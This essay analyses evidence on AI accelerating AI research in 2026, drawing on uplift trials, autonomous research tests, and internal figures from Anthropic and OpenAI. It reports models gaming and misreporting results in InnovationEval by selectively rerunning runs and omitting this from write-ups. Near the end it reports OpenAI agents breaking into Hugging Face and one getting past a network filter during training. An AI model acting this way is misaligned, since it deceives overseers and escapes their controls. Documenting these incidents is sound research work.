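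The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down, which is a good reason to be suspicious of self-reported speed-ups. Measuring productivity in lines of code would probably also have shown a clear gain. According to Kwa, the ten developers who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed.

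The result applies to experts working on familiar code with early-2025 models, and it is imprecise even for them. The reanalysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. Tasks could plausibly take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. It puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%, so the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed such developers in general.

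METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers used coding agents, which carry out a programming job over many steps instead of suggesting a few lines at a time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
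| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The change in sign suggests that AI became more useful during 2025, but both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR also considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the uplift. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, which would have shown a tenfold uplift. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

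Other problems affected the tasks that stayed in the experiment. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of a different quality when they used AI, for example by writing more tests or documentation.

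Such trials get harder to run as AI improves. If AI makes every task three times as fast, a developer who must do a randomly chosen half without it takes twice as long as one who can always use it. Few people will accept that for $50 an hour, and those who benefit most from AI will be the first to refuse. Trials of this kind would therefore work worst around the time a 3x AI arrived.

### The same task with two models

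Researchers can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI and varying which model they get. METR tried this in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model about four months older. They all had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model as much as possible. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

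This design solves two problems of the earlier trials, because nobody has to work without AI and participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But the trial has to compare different people, so differences in their skill make the result noisier. METR presented the study as an unpolished research note, with less review than its full reports receive.

Participants reached that result 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, a large difference for models released only a few months apart. The pilot had no group without AI, so it didn't measure how much Fable 5 helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made participants 1.5 times as fast as they would have been alone, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast. For Fable 5 to triple their speed on this task, Opus 4.6 would have to make them about 1.7 times as fast.

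The figure also depends on how soon the task runs out of easy improvements. Suppose participants find most of the possible savings within four hours and little after that. A slight advantage from the better model could then equal the gain from several hours of extra work, even though the two groups' scripts run at almost the same speed.

The task suits AI unusually well because the script's running time gives a clear score, which most research work lacks. An agent can repeatedly change something, measure the effect and keep the change if it helps.

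On everyday programming, the difference between two good models may be much smaller. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard on what happened when a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 for about two and a half weeks. Developers who had used it in Anthropic's coding tool mostly went back to Opus 4.8, yet they got code accepted into their projects at nearly the same rate as before. Five model upgrades during 2026 had no reliable effect on that rate either, although developers using a coding agent for the first time got much more work accepted.

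Hua's result doesn't contradict METR's. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the step down from Fable 5 was smaller than the difference METR tested. A count of accepted changes also ignores their size and quality, and it may depend more on how quickly colleagues review code than on how quickly people write it. But the possibility that review limits output is also a reason not to apply a speed-up from one task to a whole job.

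### From one task to a whole job

Task uplift covers one piece of work, while research labour acceleration covers everything the staff do. To estimate the second from the first, we need to know how much of the work AI speeds up and how well doing more of that work makes up for doing too little of the rest.

Kwa provides a simple model for this. Suppose that researchers spend half of their time coding, that AI makes coding g times as fast, and that it doesn't help with anything else. If they then divide their time in the best way, the labour acceleration is

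[½g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the square root of g. When σ is zero, it gives the same result as Amdahl's law.

| Elasticity σ | Acceleration if coding is 1.8x as fast | Acceleration if coding is 10x as fast | Coding speed needed for 3x AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | No speed is enough |
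| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 42x |
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 9x |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 5x |

If the 1.8x speed-up from METR's pilot held for all coding, moving from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would make the staff as a whole only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. To make the staff three times as fast by speeding up coding alone, AI would have to make coding at least five times as fast, even if coding substitutes well for other work. The coding speed-up needed falls quickly if AI also helps a little with everything else. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, a 1.3x speed-up on the other half of the work lowers it from 9x to about 7x.

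Kwa considers an elasticity below 0.5 implausible. From Anthropic's figures on code output, he estimates the speedup from coding agents there at about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree.

How much AI helps also depends on which tasks are counted. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks (those people did before they had AI), uplift on new tasks (those they choose once they have it), and uplift in the value of their work. An example with Kwa's formula shows how much these can differ. A researcher works 40 hours a week, half of them on coding, and gets an AI that makes coding nine times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, the best plan is still to spend half the week on coding.

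Last year's weekly tasks would now take her 22 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.8x. The tasks she does now, with nine times as much coding as before, would take 200 hours without AI, an uplift of 5x. The value of her work rises by a factor of the square root of nine, which makes the system a 3x AI for her. A perfectly run trial could measure an uplift of 1.8x or 5x for this system, depending on whether it used her old tasks or her new ones.

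A trial that uses tasks people would never have done by hand can show high uplift well before a company has a 3x AI. A trial can also show low uplift when the company already has one. METR's developers chose their own tasks, and some told METR that they now picked different ones to take advantage of agents, so the results of the second trial lie somewhere between the two kinds of uplift.

### Research without human help

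Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI can make a discovery in machine learning by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. Owen and Bye chose a recent human-written paper about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seen this paper. Each model had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The models came up with ideas, programmed them, analysed the results and decided what to try next, all without help.

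Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement, but its method made training much slower. The part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% after adjusting for training time, and even that seems to have come from techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had obtained. They repeated almost identical training runs, whose results vary by chance, and a useless method could look good in its luckiest run. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods as more original than they were. Anyone who used such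 results would have to check each one, which would take up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

The models failed partly because they lacked ideas, but they also had trouble carrying out a good idea and interpreting failed experiments. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra, which got the highest score, rebuilt part of the technique without citing a source. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. A researcher who knew that the technique worked would probably have looked for a mistake in the code. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

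The test may be harsher than it looks, because SDPO is a published success and many human attempts to invent a training technique fail. To know how far AI is behind a typical researcher, we would need to give human researchers the same problem and the same amount of chip time. The results also cover only one technique, on which a model may do unusually well or badly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions, and the human researchers who had written the originals graded the resulting papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and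 these graders rejected both papers.

Kirgis and colleagues call this method "shadow evaluation". It has an advantage over ordinary peer review, where overworked reviewers often disagree and may miss serious flaws, because the original authors know the problem well and can tell whether an answer is good. But they may prefer answers that resemble their own, and two papers are a small sample. The agents were also given a question that experts had already judged worth asking, whereas a superhuman AI researcher would also have to find such questions.

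In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, improved on the methods it started from in only one of 15 attempts at a research task. Newer models do better, but still not well enough to replace staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

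### Why 3x AI may come long before full automation

AI helped a great deal when people used it on a task with a clear score, and achieved little when it had to choose and judge research ideas alone. But METR's participants could also correct the AI or steer it away from a dead end, while the agents in the other tests had nobody to do so. InnovationEval also had a clear score, and the agents still failed. A score seems to help most when many small changes each bring some improvement, as in speeding up a script, and less when nearly every attempt fails and the difficulty is working out why.

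This pattern matters for the order of the levels because a 3x AI can have all of these weaknesses. It has to save the staff a lot of time, but people can still choose the research questions, notice false claims and decide when to abandon an approach. If an AI does a job instantly and checking the result takes a person a third as long as doing the job by hand, the work goes three times as fast, however untrustworthy the AI is. For tenfold speed, checking can take at most a tenth as long. A superhuman AI researcher has to be reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work.

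The staff can also give the AI only the work it does well. Success rates vary a lot even within engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code for running finished models. People can use the agents for monitoring and still write most of that code themselves. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

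If coding and optimisation keep improving quickly while judgement improves slowly, a company could have a 3x AI for years before it has a superhuman AI researcher. But the experiments show that AI's abilities are uneven now, and give little evidence of how long that will last. Owen and Bye expect that the models they tested would score far better than those of a year earlier, and describe progress as exceptionally fast. A 3x AI would also help its developers work on the remaining weaknesses.

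Companies might also need less judgement from AI agents than these tests suggest, because they can run thousands of agents on a problem and one success may make up for many failures. This works well if an easy test can identify the success. In InnovationEval, however, the agents' reports made failures look like successes, so more attempts would have produced more false claims for people to check. P-Zero Research's preliminary results on research taste are a better reason to expect a short gap, but they don't show that a model would pursue a good idea through repeated failed experiments.

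Repeated shadow evaluations on new papers could show whether the gap is closing. If the original authors began to accept the agents' answers as often as those of good human researchers, one of the main obstacles between 3x AI and the superhuman AI researcher would be disappearing. Evaluators would have to keep finding new problems, because each new model may have been trained on the solutions to the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

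## Measurements inside AI companies: where the sequence stands in late 2026

An AI company's own records can show whether its models as a whole are improving faster than they used to, which trials on single tasks can't. Outsiders rarely see such records, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of its own, and OpenAI published two studies of how its researchers use agents. Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace, mostly because of AI, and may already have a 3x AI. The evidence from OpenAI points to a smaller effect.

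### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and the amount of code that research teams wrote. They also held about fifteen interviews. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

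The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged, based on everything its staff saw, that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project held this view, with some disagreement.

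METR had not expected this, because improvements get harder to find and progress also depends on compute. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

The unreleased models greatly affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

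It matters a lot whether the company had one jump or is now moving faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index normally rises 8 points a year. A single jump of 7 points would bring one year's rise to 15 points, 1.9 times the normal rate, but the next year's rise would be 8 again. The internal models came after the jump and continue the steeper trend, so a single jump no longer explains the data well. Still, three models and one year are not much data for estimating a rate.

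#### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI causes around 80% of the present acceleration, a number METR considers very uncertain. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

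In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. The mistaken self-reports in METR's first uplift trial are another reason to doubt them.

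A twelvefold gain in labour could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Under the square-root rule for compute losses, labour that is 12 times as fast makes software improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.0 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's main estimate, even a 10x AI would make overall progress 3.2 times as fast. So the staff are right only if scarce compute wastes most of the extra labour, and exaggeration seems more likely.

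Anthropic's staff say that AI still mostly assists people. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, summarising METR's conclusion that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. But Anthropic has already sped up a great deal with systems well short of a superhuman AI researcher, which fits the view that 3x AI comes clearly before full automation.

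METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within the next twelve months. It found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. But its staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information, so they are not confident that they found them all.

#### Reasons for doubt

METR may have overestimated the acceleration. AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, on which AI has been improving fastest, and Anthropic may have gained less on open-ended work. Its progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. But METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly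 than the models' real-world effects.

The public can't examine most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details about what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too.

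METR's full case may be stronger than the one it could publish, as Zvi infers from the redactions. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Someone who doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration has little to consult except METR's judgement. The rise in the benchmark scores is less open to dispute.

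### Less acceleration across the industry

Measurements that combine several companies' models show much less acceleration than Anthropic's own series. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% above Epoch's figure.

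Pooling data from several developers can hide an acceleration at one of them. Suppose one company gains 14 points every year, while another gains 8 points in the first year and 15 in the second. The second company's annual gain grows by a factor of 1.9, but the average gain of the two companies rises from 11 to 14.5 points, a factor of only 1.3. A trend that follows the best model from any company can change even less, since a company that was behind may catch up without surpassing the best model. Public data also leave out the newest internal models, which account for part of Anthropic's acceleration.

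If the public data are merely late, other companies' acceleration will become visible when they release their current models. If Anthropic was instead catching up after a slow start, its growth should fall back towards that of its competitors. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year somewhat support the catch-up explanation, since OpenAI has access to its own unreleased models, but the comparison is loose because Epoch's trend includes OpenAI's models and covers most of the same months. Comparing OpenAI's current pace with its own pace in 2024 would be more informative.

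### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic sets its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. Cotra (2026) explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

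By Greenblatt's main estimate, this threshold falls between 3x AI and 10x AI. Overall progress doubles when software improves 3.5 times as fast, which requires a labour acceleration of between 4x and 5x. So Anthropic could have a 3x AI for some time before reaching its own threshold.

Anthropic's statements about AI's role in its research have changed quickly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models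 Show Early Signs of* (2026). METR later compared this public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5x. The company gave a figure of 1.7x in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR arrived at 1.9x by adding newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Part of the rise from 1.5x to 1.9x therefore comes from better data, so the three numbers don't show how fast the company sped up during those weeks.

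In early November, Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Her reading is plausible. An acceleration of 1.9x is slightly short of a doubling, with an interval that extends well to either side, but the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing and sees no clear obstacle, so it would be odd for the company to expect less than a doubling. The comparison period could change the answer. METR's lasted until October 2025, when AI may already have been helping, so a comparison with progress before AI helped might show more acceleration. But the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, which would be higher than METR's baseline, and so show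 less acceleration, if Anthropic was unusually slow in those years.

The second condition is also open to interpretation. As Cotra describes the policy, AI need only be a plausible cause of the doubling, and METR's estimate easily meets that standard. A stricter reading would require AI alone to double the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, it has by itself raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands in relation to the policy.

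### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

In a comment that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated this trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Technologies usually spread along an S-curve, but two points can't show where it will level off.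 Work that is hard to specify or check may take much longer to automate than the first quarter of the work did.

The index is also hard to compare with METR's findings. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research labour would be only 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. For research labour to be three times as fast, AI would have to make the remaining 74% of the work more than twice as fast, so most of the benefit would come from assistance. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings might overstate how much of it Claude led.

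The company's figures for code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of it, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5x speed-up from coding agents is based on these figures and assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI can easily write long code.

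### OpenAI's measurements

In its first report, dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In January, the median researcher had hardly used the company's agents, but by mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

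Running time is a weak measure of help, because an agent can run for hours on work nobody needs. A better sign in the September report is that researchers ask each other for help less often. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with technical problems saw fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown a lot over that period, so AI may not explain the increase.

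The second report, published on 18 November, gives estimates of how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers set them.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. So if the tasks in each group stayed equally hard, the length of task agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

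The rise in the agents' success rate may not mean that they improved. OpenAI counts tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes the company's warning that changes in this choice may explain part of the rise. The effect could be large because success rates range from 25% for writing code to run finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. If researchers made only these two kinds of request, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the average success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

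Between these extremes, agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions and 29% of attempts to build environments for training and evaluating models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader averages of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

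The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. The November figures weaken that reading for the tasks researchers delegate, but they don't refute it for research as a whole, since people may have learned which tasks to delegate.

#### Who has the ideas

OpenAI asked the researchers behind two recent models where the central ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the second report, pretraining researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked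 well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea that came up in conversation can't be divided cleanly, but they suggest that AI has begun to contribute to the part of research at which the agents in InnovationEval failed. The researchers still thought they had better judgement than AI about which ideas were worth pursuing, but one had no confidence that this advantage would last. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI decided GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its publicly released models to do so.

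#### What researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. These answers allow an estimate of the labour acceleration that doesn't depend on benchmark scores.

If a team of 60 people with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, agents multiply the team's effective headcount by 1.67. The labour acceleration should be no higher than that, because extra speed is worth more than extra staff. The question of how much compute a team would give up to keep its agents gives an even lower figure. If labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, a team's willingness to give up 30% of its compute implies a labour acceleration of 1.43. If AI accelerated its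 labour threefold, the team should be willing to give up two-thirds of its compute.

By this measure OpenAI is far from a 3x AI, but the survey is not very reliable. Losing colleagues for three months disrupts a team in ways that never having had them would not, so people may refuse a trade that would be fair in the long run. Some may also have imagined going back to weaker agents rather than having none. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer together with a 2024 model. To each of those 27, the model is worth more than an additional engineer, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 1.67 unless an engineer is worth much less than a researcher.

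### From overall speed-up to labour acceleration

To compare METR's result with Greenblatt's levels, one can apply his formula for the overall speed-up in reverse. METR did not publish the resulting figure, which is calculated from its numbers.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old rate. Software supplies two-fifths of progress in Greenblatt's formula, so software must be improving (1.72 − 0.6)/0.4 = 2.8 times as fast. The labour acceleration then depends on how much of the extra speed Anthropic loses for lack of compute.

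| Acceleration at Anthropic | Due to AI | Software speed-up | Labour, 25% loss | Labour, 50% loss | Labour, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.24 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.5x (low end of the index interval) | 1.40 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.9x (central estimate) | 1.72 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 2.8x (high end of the index interval) | 2.44 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 21 |
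| 3x (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.60 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 25 |

On the central estimate, Anthropic has passed the 3x level under all three assumptions about compute. With a 25% loss, it has passed only narrowly, and modest changes to the inputs would put it below 3x. The labour acceleration is 2.6x if software supplies 60% of progress, as newer efficiency estimates suggest, and 2.5x if AI causes half of the acceleration instead of 80%.

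A tighter compute bottleneck makes the labour figure higher, because AI must then be helping more to produce the same overall acceleration. Together, the square-root rule and METR's numbers imply that Anthropic already has something close to a 10x AI, which is hard to believe. Greenblatt's 10x AI feels like a median engineer at a leading AI company, and such an engineer would not fail at most of the inference code that OpenAI's researchers assign to agents. It seems more likely that compute holds research back less than the square root implies, or that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

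METR's numbers are also evidence against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1.4x, well below METR's 1.72x. If compute's weight is only one-fifth, the same elasticity allows 1.72x, but only if the labour acceleration is about 5x. This assumes that Anthropic's compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. In its published findings, METR ruled out faster growth only for training compute, so extra chips for experiments could also have contributed to the speed-up.

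If the software speed-up in the *AI 2027* scenario grows steadily, it passes 2.8 in September or October 2026. By the conversion, Anthropic would therefore be roughly on schedule, rather than several months ahead, where Zvi puts it.

#### Whether this counts as a 3x AI

METR compares Anthropic with itself in 2024 and 2025, when its staff already used AI to some extent, while Greenblatt compares staff with people who have only the AI of January 2023. If AI already made the staff 1.2 times as fast during METR's baseline period, using Greenblatt's baseline would raise the estimate from a factor of 3.4 to about 4.

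Greenblatt's rule that the AI may cost no more than salaries could disqualify the system, and OpenAI's figures show how easily a company might break it. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Average use was therefore at least $3,260 a day, or about $815,000 over 250 working days, which is probably more than the average salary. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, and Anthropic's spending may be different. But the median at OpenAI rose by 62% in one month, so a company close to the limit in October could soon have been far over it.

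The conversion also counts any gain from work that no employee would otherwise do, such as mass-producing training environments, although Greenblatt meant to exclude such gains.

A comparison with April suggests that either the converted figure is too high or earlier estimates were too low. In April, Redwood Research estimated the labour acceleration at Anthropic at about 1.55x. To reach 3.4x by October, the gain above normal speed would have had to grow from 0.55 to 2.4, doubling in less than three months on average. In Kokotajlo's median forecast, the gain in coding speed doubles every five months. Such a jump is possible, since staff changed models several times in between, but it would be much faster than even people who expect short timelines had assumed.

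OpenAI looks further behind. If AI caused the whole 17% difference between OpenAI's growth on the index and Epoch's trend, the labour acceleration would be about 1.6 with a 25% loss and 2.0 under the square-root rule. The 1.6 figure is close to the 1.67 from the headcount question, but the inputs are so rough that this may be a coincidence.

The odds that Anthropic had a 3x AI in October 2026 are somewhat better than even if one ignores the spending limit, and about even if one applies it. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI had reached that level. Under Greenblatt's main estimate, a 10x AI would require an overall acceleration of about 3.75x if AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration. That is above the range METR considered unsurprising.

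## Observed delays: from trained model to release to everyday use

If Anthropic had a 3x AI in October 2026, hardly anyone outside the company could use it. The newest models in METR's assessment were unreleased, and firms were still learning to work with the models already on sale. A capability level can therefore exist well before the rest of the world notices. Developers wait before releasing a model, the firms that buy it need time to get more done with it, and many other firms start using it even later.

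### From trained model to release

The Indian Express gives the months in which Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training. The last column shows how long each had gone unreleased when METR published its assessment on 5 November.

| Model | Training finished | Time without release |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July | 14 to 18 weeks |
| Model 3 | August or September | 5 to 14 weeks |
| Model 4 | September or October | 1 to 9 weeks |

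The full delays are longer, because none of the three models had come out by then. Some models never come out, and METR's list also includes one from 2022 that Anthropic has not released.

The same delay hides more progress when models improve faster. If Anthropic improves its models 1.9 times as fast as it used to, a four-month delay hides as much progress as a delay of about seven and a half months did at the old pace. Outsiders would fall further behind even if the company released its models as promptly as before. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish admits that outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast progress is, because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

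Official reports arrive late too. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the models it had on 15 July. In the private version, Anthropic was less confident than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this sixteen weeks after 15 July, by which time Anthropic had trained at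 least two more models.

A company can also announce a model but restrict who gets it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, METR added an early version to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. People without access could read about what the model could do, so they could see evidence of a level before feeling its effects.

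Safety problems lengthened the delays at OpenAI. In July, the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from graded attempts, stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

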